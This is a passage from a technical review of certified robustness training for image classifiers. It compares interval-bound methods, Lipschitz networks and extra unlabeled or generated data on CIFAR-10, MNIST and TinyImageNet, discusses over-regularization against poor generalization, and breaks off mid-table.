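At 2/255, going from IBP to MTL-IBP raised natural accuracy by 11.3 points and certified accuracy by 8.4. Standard training reached 91.27% natural accuracy with this network, so relaxing the loss recovered nearly half of the natural accuracy IBP had lost. Every relaxed method beat IBP on both measures using the same 50,000 images, which is hard to explain if a shortage of images was the main limit on IBP.

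At 8/255, natural accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but certified accuracy rose by only 0.13 points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images. This gain is too small to distinguish from the effect of a different random seed. TAPS and STAPS certified slightly fewer images than plain IBP.

The gain from relaxing the regularization depends less on the absolute size of the radius than on how demanding that radius is for the dataset. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP was 9.2 points better than IBP in natural accuracy and 7.9 points better in certified accuracy. On MNIST, IBP already reached a certified accuracy of 98.26% at a radius of 0.1 and 93.80% at 0.3, and the best relaxed method improved these by only 0.26 and 0.15 points.

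### Why relaxing helps less at large radii

The row for adversarial training suggests one reason, because it roughly indicates how robust this network could be if no proof were required. At 2/255, IBP's accuracy under attack was 16 points below that of adversarial training, and MTL-IBP recovered about 70% of the gap. At 8/255, IBP was only half a point below. Adversarial training therefore gets almost as many images wrong as IBP at that radius, and interval bounds can't be responsible for its errors. EDAC, a more recent form of adversarial training that Mao and colleagues also tested, reached 42.48% under attack at 8/255, which still leaves IBP about 7 points to gain.

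The same row shows that the constraint still reduces natural accuracy at 8/255. The adversarially trained network had the same accuracy under attack as MTL-IBP but 24 points more natural accuracy. Over-regularization may well explain much of the natural accuracy lost at this radius, but it explains little of the certified accuracy.

A second reason is that looser networks become harder to prove robust as the radius grows. A complete verifier has to consider a neuron's on and off cases separately, unless the neuron stays on or stays off throughout the region. Enlarging the region can only add neurons that switch, and each of them can double the number of cases. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of switching neurons by feeding networks 50 noisy copies of each image. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the IBP network's share was about a third of the EDAC network's. The interval loss therefore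 makes proofs easier, which matters more at large radii, and relaxing it gives up some of this advantage.

The benchmark's plots of certified accuracy against tightness fit this account. At the smaller radius, looser networks always certified more images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the larger radius, where all the networks were much tighter, the loosest network did not necessarily certify the most. Mao and colleagues conclude that careless relaxation can lower certified accuracy at that radius.

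For some images, the choice of method also makes no difference. Mao and colleagues tested six certified networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images. At a radius of 0.3, all six failed to certify the same 452 images. If the networks had failed independently, there would have been almost no such images. The best network failed on 605 images, so the other five shared about three quarters of its failures. At a radius of 0.1, they shared 93 of the best network's 148 failures.

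Relaxing the loss from IBP to MTL-IBP did not help with these images. They may be ambiguous, or unlike anything in the training set, in which case more data might help. But all six methods use interval bounds somewhere in the loss, so that shared constraint could also explain why they all fail on these images.

### When tighter bounds train worse networks

SABR and MTL-IBP reduce the influence of loose bounds. Another option is to train with tighter bounds. The loss would then be closer to the true worst case and would constrain the weights less to keep interval arithmetic accurate. If over-regularization were the whole problem, tighter bounds should work at least as well as SABR and MTL-IBP.

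Training with tighter bounds has repeatedly produced worse networks than training with IBP, which has the loosest bounds. This is known as the *paradox of certified training*, after a 2022 paper by Jovanović et al. According to Mao et al.'s summary, Jovanović et al. attribute the paradox to discontinuity and sensitivity in the losses that tighter bounds produce, while Lee et al. (2021) attribute it to a lack of smoothness.

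A single ReLU whose input lies between −l and u shows how a discontinuity can arise. Some methods bound the ReLU from below by a straight line, choosing the line 0 if l is larger than u and the line x if u is larger. When l and u are nearly equal, a tiny change to a weight can switch the choice, and the lower bound at the left end of the input range jumps from 0 to −l. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small, predictable effects, so such jumps can disrupt it. Interval bounds avoid this problem because they don't involve choosing a line. The output interval is [0, u], and u changes continuously with the weights.

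A rival explanation for underfitting is that gradient descent may fail to find weights that fit the training images well, even though the loss would allow them. The remedy would then be a loss surface that is easier to optimize, rather than a weaker constraint. Balauca and colleagues (2024) propose Gaussian smoothing, which replaces the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random nearby settings, turning jumps into slopes. If tighter bounds became clearly better than IBP's interval bounds once the loss was smooth, that would support the optimization explanation. According to Mao and colleagues, though, interval bounds were still the most effective choice for training in 2025.

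CTBENCH includes a small test of the paradox, comparing CROWN-IBP with IBP. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers but bounds the final output with sloping lines, so its bounds are tighter than those of IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it certified fewer images than IBP (32.59% against 35.28%), as the paradox predicts. At 2/255 it certified slightly more (57.11% against 55.99%), and on TinyImageNet it was 2.3 points better. The paradox is therefore weaker at small radii, where relaxing IBP also works best.

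### Tuning for both accuracies at once

Kaulen and colleagues compared methods over the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, rather than by a single pair of accuracies for each method. For each method, they looked for the *Pareto front*, the set of networks that no other network beats on one accuracy while at least matching on the other. An automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings per method and benchmark, using verifiers that need little compute to estimate certified accuracy. A complete verifier then checked a selection of the best networks.

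The following pairs give natural and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The retuned results are those Kaulen and colleagues selected to compare with CTBENCH.

| Method | 2/255, CTBENCH | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, CTBENCH | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
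| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

At 2/255, the relaxed methods are still better after retuning. Retuned MTL-IBP is 10.7 points better than retuned IBP in natural accuracy and 8.6 points better in certified accuracy, and the combined Pareto front consists only of SABR and MTL-IBP networks. At 8/255, retuning shrinks the difference in natural accuracy from 5.8 points to 3.2, and all four methods contribute to the combined front. Better tuning probably explains part of the apparent benefit of relaxation at this larger radius.

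Shrinking the box, as SABR does, may help more on TinyImageNet than the CTBENCH results indicate. SABR certified only about one percentage point more than IBP in CTBENCH, but 5.82 points more after both were retuned. Retuned SABR reached 42.10% natural and 27.42% certified accuracy, compared with 30.58% and 20.96% in CTBENCH. Retuned IBP reached 32.12% and 21.60%.

For IBP, one of the most important settings in the search was the weight of the natural loss, which earlier work had reduced to zero or left out. The search often kept this weight higher, and for longer. This relaxes IBP by giving the interval term less weight, so the retuned networks are no longer examples of the pure method. At 8/255, however, strengthening the constraint by training at a radius larger than the test radius gave higher certified accuracy.

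CROWN-IBP shifts from its tighter bounds to plain interval bounds during training, and the search could choose how far. At 2/255, it did better when it kept more of the tighter bounds to the end. At 8/255, it had to finish with almost pure IBP. The retuned version beats IBP by 7 points in natural accuracy and 5 points in certified accuracy at 2/255, so at this radius there is no paradox left to explain. (Not all of this comes from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues also left out a shortcut that makes CROWN-IBP cheaper, because it performed better without it.)

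These absolute numbers are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is customary in the field. When they held out a fifth of the training images and chose settings on those instead, every method produced worse networks at 2/255, though this may be partly because the networks had fewer images to learn from. The search also trained each configuration only once, so some good results were luck, and they treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant.

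Low training accuracy isn't enough to establish over-regularization, since a stuck optimizer or poor settings can also cause it. Telling these causes apart would require weakening the constraint, tuning each version equally well, and measuring each version's certified accuracy on the training set. Kaulen and colleagues don't report certified training accuracy either.

The effects of the constraint and the optimizer are also hard to separate in principle. Baader and colleagues proved that large enough networks can be accurate and have nearly exact interval bounds, so a poor result can always be attributed either to the loss pushing the weights into a bad region or to the optimizer failing to find the good one. These explanations suggest different remedies, and weakening the interval term has worked best so far. Tighter bounds have helped at small radii and with careful tuning. If optimization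 were the only obstacle, it would be odd for a change as simple as a smaller box to remove so much of the difficulty, though a smaller box may also make the loss easier to optimize.

### The cost of verification

Relaxed networks are more accurate but harder to verify. IBP alone proves almost nothing about an MTL-IBP network, so the network's certified accuracy depends on slower methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and measured how many images a fast verifier, CROWN, could prove robust and how many withstood an attack. A complete verifier has to work on the images that withstood the attack but that CROWN could not prove robust. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, these images made up 4% of the test set for IBP, 18% for SABR and 19% for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, the shares were 3%, 4% and 6%.

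These images take a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, complete verification of the selected networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours and left the Pareto fronts unchanged.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs, for which Kaulen contributed six MTL-IBP networks. He had first run α,β-CROWN, the verifier that went on to win the contest, on 10,000 test images per network. Even with 1,000 seconds per task, it ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. These timeouts alone took about 830 hours.

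| Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The first network's natural accuracy is about 8 points below that of standard training in CTBENCH, compared with 24 points below for plain IBP. Timeouts were most common at 2/255, where relaxation also brings the largest gains. The table contains no IBP networks, so it can't show by itself that relaxation caused the timeouts, but the shares of undecided images above also suggest that it did.

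The wide network at 2/255 shows how this makes certified accuracy a less reliable measure of robustness. It certified almost 6 points less than the narrower network but had more than twice as many timeouts. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the narrower one's 72.6%. If none were, the wide network's would be almost 6 points lower. We can't tell which network is more robust until a better verifier resolves those images.

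Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future methods aim for networks that fast verifiers can handle, instead of certifying a few more images by giving verifiers ever longer time limits. That would probably mean restoring some of the regularization that SABR and MTL-IBP removed.

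## Whether Lipschitz networks fit the training set and fail on the test set

The evidence on interval-trained networks did not include their certified accuracy on the training set. Lipschitz networks take little compute to certify, so Prach and Lampert could measure this accuracy for them and test whether they fail to fit their data or fail to generalize. All of Prach and Lampert's experiments use the Euclidean norm, mostly at the usual radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

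### Fitting CIFAR-10 robustly

Prach and Lampert trained two Lipschitz networks, a convolutional network built from convex potential layers (CPL) and a fully connected network with eight almost-orthogonal layers (AOL). The loss subtracts a fixed offset from the score of the correct class before computing the cross-entropy, so it stays high until the correct class leads by more than the offset. A certificate at radius ε requires a lead of √2·ε, so the usual offset of ¼ corresponds to a radius of about 0.18, slightly more than the 0.14 used in the evaluation. For this experiment, they raised the offset to √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. They also switched off augmentation and trained for 3,000 epochs.

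Both networks fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected one had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius. Both did much worse on the test set at every radius.

The near-perfect fit at radius 1 also means that almost all CIFAR-10 training images are at a distance of at least 2 from the other classes. So, as in the maximum norm, overlap between classes can't limit a network on these images at the usual radius.

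For a more typical training run, with augmentation and the usual offset, Prach and Lampert give exact numbers. The CPL network had 93% certified accuracy on the training set and 62% on the test set at 36/255. In terms of the earlier identity,

38 points of test error = 7 points of training error + 31 points of generalization gap.

More than four fifths of the certified error appears only on new images. Augmentation probably causes some of the 7 points of training error, so the true share may be higher. An ordinary network on the same images had 100% natural accuracy on the training set and 94% on the test set.

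Fitting the training set this well took many epochs. That may be why the same two researchers wrote in 2023 that fitting the data seemed the bigger challenge for Lipschitz networks. A network that seems unable to fit after a few hundred epochs may only need more training.

### More images or more training

If too few images are the problem, test accuracy should keep rising as the training set grows. Prach and Lampert trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with the number of epochs inversely proportional to the subset's size so that every network got the same compute. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified test accuracy at radius 36/255.

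Compute had a much weaker effect. With the training set held fixed, longer training improved certified accuracy at first, but the curves flattened. (The equal-compute design may slightly exaggerate the effect of data, because the networks on small subsets saw each image many more times and had more opportunity to overfit.)

The gains can't stay at 5 points indefinitely. Prach and Lampert repeated the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and they describe accuracy as following a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve in the logarithm of the number of images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy starts near chance and rises slowly, as at the bottom of the curve. CIFAR-10 lies in the steep middle, and MNIST flattens out near the top. No single dataset shows the whole curve, so the S shape partly depends on assuming that the three datasets behave alike.

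At the rate of the steep part of the curve, going from 62% to 92% would take six doublings, from 50,000 real images to 3.2 million. The curve has to flatten before 100%, so the actual number would be larger.

Prach and Lampert offer two intuitions for why accuracy should grow with the logarithm of the training set size. First, suppose that the answer for a test image depends only on its k nearest training images. The nth image added to the training set then has a chance of about k/n of being one of them, so each doubling of the set adds the same expected number of useful images. Second, the distance to the nearest training image should shrink like n^(−1/28), given their estimate of 28 effective dimensions. Over realistic training set sizes, this is close to a straight line in log n, and the measured distances on CIFAR-10 roughly follow it.

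The distance argument seems incomplete, though. Doubling the training set brings the nearest neighbour only about 2.4% closer, which is a small change to account for 5 points of accuracy. A network probably learns other things from the extra images besides the positions of nearby examples.

The convolutional and fully connected networks performed very similarly after long training. In ordinary image classification, convolution helps a lot because it builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Schmidt and colleagues had hoped that such assumptions would let networks learn robustly from fewer images, but the assumptions helped very little in these experiments.

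### Directions that only an ordinary network can use

In the hypercube problem, a tiny coordinate reveals the label, but an attack can erase it, and the large coordinates are too hard to learn from. Prach and Lampert used principal components to look for the same structure in CIFAR-10. Principal components are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Prach and Lampert kept only some components of each image, turned the results back into images, and trained an ordinary network and a CPL network on these images.

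| Components kept | Share of variance | Natural test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified training accuracy, Lipschitz network | Certified test accuracy, Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | about 9% | about 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The directions from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on them reaches 85% accuracy, while a Lipschitz network does no better than guessing. The first 16 directions contain most of the variance. A Lipschitz network can memorize the training set using only these directions if augmentation is off, but networks trained on them generalize poorly.

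Keeping both groups and removing everything in between comes closest to the hypercube. The ordinary network then reaches 86%, while the Lipschitz network certifies only 35% of the test images. As in the hypercube, the data has large features that a robust network can memorize without learning much, and faint features that generalize but don't help that network.

The comparison between the hypercube and CIFAR-10 fails in the row for components 1–512. Every learner can only guess on unseen corners of the hypercube once the faint coordinate is removed, but removing the 2,560 faintest directions from CIFAR-10 lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by only 3 points. The ordinary network can therefore reach high accuracy using either the faint directions or the larger ones. On the same 512 components, it gets 91% and the Lipschitz network gets 61%, so a 30-point gap remains without the faintest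 directions. The mechanism could still be at work in a less visible form, because some of the remaining directions are also fairly weak and faint features need not lie along principal components.

It is not clear that components 513–3072 are too small for any robust classifier to use, even though they hold only 2% of the variance. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so the total variance is about 3,072/16 = 192. Two percent of that is 3.8, so this part of an image has a typical length of about 2, far more than the radius of 0.14. Two images typically differ by about 2.8 in these directions, while robustness requires a separation of only 0.28. By this estimate, a network could memorize most of the training images robustly. But the variation is spread over 2,560 directions with a standard deviation of about 0.04 each, so an attack of size 0.14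 exceeds the typical variation in any one of them. The Lipschitz network's failure therefore shows that these features are hard to use robustly, but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

The last 1,024 components are a clearer example. They contain 0.02% of the variance. Restricted to these components, an image typically has length 0.2, and two images are typically about 0.28 apart. Regions of radius 0.14 around two such images just touch, which leaves almost no room for a robust classifier. An ordinary network still classifies 39% of test images correctly from these components, almost four times the rate of guessing.

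### One architecture, two losses

Lipschitz networks usually leave out parts that help ordinary networks, such as batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. Their poor test results might come from these omissions instead of from robustness. To check this, Prach and Lampert built a single Lipschitz architecture and changed only the loss:

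loss = cross-entropy of softmax(s / (std(s) + t) − y).

Here s is the list of class scores, std(s) is their standard deviation, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and t is a constant that sets the trade-off.

With t = 0, the size of the scores has no effect. After the division, scores with an original spread of 0.001 have the same spread as scores with an original spread of 1, so the network can classify images with margins too small to certify. With t = 0.1, scores with an original spread of 0.001 have a spread of only about 0.01 after the division, and the network has to produce larger differences between scores to lower its loss.

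| t | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The architecture generalizes about as well as an ordinary network when training does not reward robustness. No value of t gave good results on both measures.

The 1-Lipschitz constraint rules out no decision boundary that a network with a finite Lipschitz constant can produce, which helps explain the high natural accuracy. Dividing such a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. The division also makes the margins tiny if the constant is large, and the loss determines how much small margins matter in training. *Pay attention to your loss* also attributes the balance between accuracy and robustness to the loss, and lists the difficulty of training Lipschitz networks as a limitation.

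The experiment shows that missing components don't explain the low natural accuracy, but not that this architecture could be both accurate and robust, since the network that reached 93.2% accuracy lost its margins in doing so.

### The claim that Lipschitz networks lack capacity

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of network. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, they write that the best Lipschitz methods tend to underfit. Their example is LiResNet, a Lipschitz network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Enlarging it beyond about a dozen blocks with 512 channels each brings diminishing gains, and they report that at that size it still cannot overfit CIFAR-10.

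Their explanation resembles the one for deep interval-trained networks, since slack in the layers' bounds multiplies with depth. If training keeps this exaggerated bound small, the network's output changes more slowly with its input than it has to, and very deep networks end up over-regularized.

Hu and colleagues tested ways of adding capacity and measured certified test accuracy at 36/255:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
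|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| with 8 fully connected layers added | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| with 16 fully connected layers added | 73.7% | 44.0% |
| with 8 added layers, orthogonal weights | 75.6% | 46.5% |

The last row is the best evidence that the constraint is too strong. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every input, so multiplying the bounds of such layers does not loosen their combined bound. Switching the fully connected part of the network from 8 ordinary layers to orthogonal ones raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, whereas adding 8 more ordinary layers raised it by less than half a point.

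However, these are test accuracies, so the gain may come from better generalization instead of a better fit. The networks trained on generated images as well as the real ones, so they had to fit many more than 50,000 images. Prach and Lampert's networks had an easier task and trained for 3,000 epochs without augmentation. Their result still disproves the general claim that Lipschitz networks are too limited to overfit CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show that LiResNet could have overfit it under its own training schedule.

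Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, give a theoretical argument for limited capacity. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on a given sample. With high probability, up to a small sampling term,

training margin loss ≥ test error − 2 × complexity.

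The margin loss is 1 for a wrong answer, falls as the margin grows and reaches 0 at a margin of τ. For networks with Lipschitz constant L, the complexity is at most L/τ times the average length of an input. Because a small L limits the complexity, Lai and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz networks cannot reduce the training loss very far.

The first inequality is a standard generalization bound, rearranged. It implies that a class with low complexity has similar training and test performance, which is the opposite of what Prach and Lampert measured. The two are compatible because the bound allows a large gap at small certified radii. A CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 after subtracting the mean, so for L = 1 the complexity term is only known to be at most 28/τ. Since the test error can't exceed 1, the inequality guarantees a positive training loss only if τ is above 28, which corresponds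 to a certified radius of nearly 20. At radius 0.14 or even 1, it places no limit on how well a Lipschitz network can fit CIFAR-10.

The practical part of the work holds up better. Lai and colleagues build orthogonal layers from a formula for reflections, W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which gives an orthogonal matrix W for any V with independent columns. They also propose the logit annealing loss,

loss = −T(1 − p)^β · log p,

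where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset from its score and dividing all scores by the temperature T. The new part is the factor (1 − p)^β. With their choice of β = 5, it multiplies the loss by 0.03 at p = 0.5 and by 0.00001 at p = 0.9. Images with a comfortable margin therefore almost stop influencing the training, and the network can use its limited capacity for the others.

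If capacity is scarce, such a loss should help most where there is most to fit. The following certified accuracies are for the larger CIFAR version of their network, BRONet, and for the ImageNet version, first without and then with the new loss:

| Dataset | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.2% → 70.6% | 57.1% → 57.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% → 40.2% | 28.6% → 29.1% | 19.2% → 20.3% |
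| ImageNet | 36.4% → 37.6% | 25.8% → 27.9% | 17.5% → 19.6% |

The loss makes hardly any difference on CIFAR-10, but it adds 1 to 2 points at every radius on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. This is roughly consistent with Lipschitz networks having enough capacity for CIFAR-10 but too little for ImageNet, although a loss that spreads margins more evenly could also improve generalization directly.

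### Larger networks on the same images

Until recently, Lipschitz networks were impractical to make very large, mainly because keeping their weight matrices orthogonal takes a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this computation by making each training step a small rotation of a matrix that is already orthogonal. It also replaces convolution with a shift of some channels to neighbouring positions. Its networks have up to 2 billion parameters. Like the 2023 work, which shares two of its authors, the paper starts from the view that Lipschitz models underfit, often even on CIFAR-100.

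These are results on CIFAR-10 without generated images:

| Network | Parameters | Natural accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| CPL XL (2022) | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet with logit annealing | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
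| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. The results in this table suggest that this is somewhat too strong. From 2021 to 2026, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by almost 12 points with the same 50,000 training images, more than two doublings of the data would add by their measure. The number of parameters explains little of this gain, since CPL XL has nearly four times as many parameters as the smaller LipNeXt but its certified accuracy is almost 7 points lower.

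The improvement from better architectures doesn't imply that the older ones underfitted, however. Prach and Lampert's CPL network had only 7 points of certified training error. With the same gap between training and test accuracy, a perfect fit would have raised its test accuracy from 62% to only 69%. The larger LipNeXt reaches 73.2%, so its gap is at most 26.8 points, compared with 31 for the CPL network. At least 4 of the 11 points of improvement must therefore come from better generalization.

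Making LipNeXt still larger raised its natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues call this *robust overfitting* and blame the small dataset, a diagnosis much closer to Prach and Lampert's than to the underfitting with which their paper begins. The effects of quadrupling the network from 64 to 256 million parameters already differ between datasets:

| Dataset | Change at 36/255 | Change at 72/255 | Change at 108/255 |
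|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +2.0 points | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| TinyImageNet | +3.0 | +4.1 | +2.8 |

Overfitting may not fully explain the drops in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images and a tenth as many per class, so a shortage of data should do at least as much harm there, yet certified accuracy rose at all three radii. On CIFAR-10, the larger network also gained 3.5 points of natural accuracy while losing 2.6 points of certified accuracy at the largest radius. Changing the constant t in Prach and Lampert's loss produces the same kind of trade-off. The larger network may therefore just be at a different point on the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy, and measuring certified accuracy on the training set would show whether it is.

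On ImageNet, larger networks still reach higher certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested networks on 400 randomly chosen classes at a radius of 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide, which gives it about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Greater depth helped up to 64 layers, but 128 layers were no better. On the full dataset at a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 40.3% with 1 billion parameters and 41.2% with 2 billion, compared with 37.6% for BRONet with 86 million.

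Each doubling of the parameters adds less than 2 points in the 400-class experiment and only about 1 point on the full dataset. These gains are consistent with underfitting on ImageNet but don't prove it, because larger networks often also generalize better, and *LipNeXt* reports no training accuracy.

### Enough capacity for 50,000 images

Prach and Lampert caution that their networks, which had enough capacity for the training set, may not have enough for the whole distribution of images. They expect larger models to help once the training set grows by a few orders of magnitude.

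The hypercube problem is an extreme example because a network can fit the training set by storing at most 50,000 labels, but must store all 4.2 million to be robust on new inputs. Photographs are more regular, so the difference is probably smaller for them.

This caveat resolves much of the conflict between the two views. On the real images of CIFAR-10 alone, the measured training accuracy is too high for much underfitting, and the 31-point gap is by far the larger problem. The same networks may well run out of capacity when they have more images to fit, whether from ImageNet or from a generator. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains from generated images eventually shrink when a Lipschitz network stays the same size.

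Certifying the training images would easily settle the disagreement about ImageNet. If the billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies not much more than 40% of them at 36/255, it underfits. If it certifies 90%, it fits the training set but generalizes poorly, like the small networks on CIFAR-10.

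## What extra unlabeled and generated data adds

More images are the natural remedy for a network that fits 50,000 images but fails on new ones. Labeled photographs are expensive, so researchers have tried unlabeled photographs and generated images. Both raise certified accuracy, but by much less than the 5 points per doubling of the data that Prach and Lampert measured on real CIFAR-10 images. How much of the failure on new images a shortage of data can explain depends largely on why these gains are so small.

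### Labels from a network that is easy to fool

Training a network to keep its prediction the same around an image doesn't require a label. The network does need one to learn which prediction is correct, but an ordinary network can supply it, and a label that comes from a model is called a *pseudo-label*. Ordinary networks are easy to attack, but nobody has attacked the unlabeled training images, so most of the pseudo-labels will be right.

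Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this idea into a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labeled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabeled images.
3. Train a second network on all the images with a robust loss.

Their robust loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty for changes in the output within the radius. Only the cross-entropy uses the label. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) applies the same procedure to regression and suggests that it works because the second model imitates the accurate first one on more of the data distribution, while the robust loss makes it robust there. The second model's robust test error was lower than that of standard training or robust training on the labeled data alone.

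Carmon and colleagues prove that the method works in the two-class Gaussian model, where robustness takes many more examples than accuracy. Suppose that n₀ labeled examples are enough for a natural error of at most one third. For a robust error of at most 0.1%, it is then enough to have either

- n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀) labeled examples, or
- n₀ labeled examples and n₀ · 288ε²√(d/n₀) unlabeled ones.

The number of examples needed grows at the same rate with the dimension d for labeled and unlabeled data. The constant is 72 times larger for unlabeled data, but such proofs usually overestimate constants. The number of labels stays at n₀.

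Wrong pseudo-labels do little harm in this model. The classifier's weights are the average of each input multiplied by its pseudo-label. If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the correct ones contribute 2/3 of the true direction θ and the wrong ones contribute −1/3 of it, which leaves θ/3. As the number of examples grows, the noise in the average shrinks towards zero and the weights approach θ/3, which points in the same direction as θ.

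In the earlier case with 3,072 coordinates, one labeled example gave a natural error of 0.9%, and averaging five labeled examples reduced the robust error from 48% to 0.5%. With one labeled example and five unlabeled ones, all five pseudo-labels are correct about 95% of the time, and the result is then the same as with five true labels.

The method needs more unlabeled examples when some of them are irrelevant. If only a share α of them is relevant to the two classes, the method needs 1/α times as many relevant examples, and therefore 1/α² times as many examples in total. At α = ½, the total is four times as large.

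The theorem therefore removes the extra demand for labels but not the extra demand for images.

### Half a million real photographs

Carmon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional photographs. They used a classifier to select these from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 comes from.

With adversarial training at 8/255 in the maximum norm, the network trained on the extra images kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Natural accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Training on the same images with an ordinary loss in both stages gave 96.4% natural accuracy but 0% accuracy under attack, so the extra images improve robustness only with a robust loss.

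Carmon and colleagues measured certified accuracy with *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They used 10,000 copies per image. The method's certificates hold with high probability rather than certainty, and they allowed an error probability of 0.1%. The extra photographs raised certified accuracy in the Euclidean norm by 5 points over the same method without them.

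A second experiment shows that labeling the extra data adds little. SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, has 73,000 standard training images and 531,000 extra ones. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the extra images and applied robust self-training, which raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Using the true labels instead added at most 1 more point.

Going from 50,000 to 550,000 images is about 3.5 doublings, so the certified gain on CIFAR-10 is roughly 1.4 points per doubling. On SVHN it was between 1.3 and 3.3 points. Even real photographs can therefore add much less than 5 points per doubling. However, these experiments used different training methods from Prach and Lampert's, and the extra CIFAR-10 photographs only approximately matched the original data.

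### Millions of generated images

An image generator can produce any number of images. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, used images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. The model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

They tested four Lipschitz architectures: LOT and GloroNet (their name for LiResNet) for the Euclidean norm, and SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net for the maximum norm. They trained each network on the real images alone or with a pool of 1, 5 or 10 million generated images.

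Each epoch still consisted of 50,000 images, 30% real and 70% from the generated pool. Over 600 epochs, a network therefore trained on 21 million generated samples, which used each image about 21 times with a pool of 1 million and about twice with a pool of 10 million. Each real image was used about 180 times, instead of 600 times without generated data.

The following pairs give natural and certified test accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 36/255 for the first two networks and 8/255 for the others:

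| Network | Epochs | Real images only | With generated images | Best pool | Certified gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large | 600 | 76.62 / 64.39 | 81.42 / 69.05 | 5 million | 4.66 |
| GloroNet, large | 2,400 | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 | 5 million | 2.91 |
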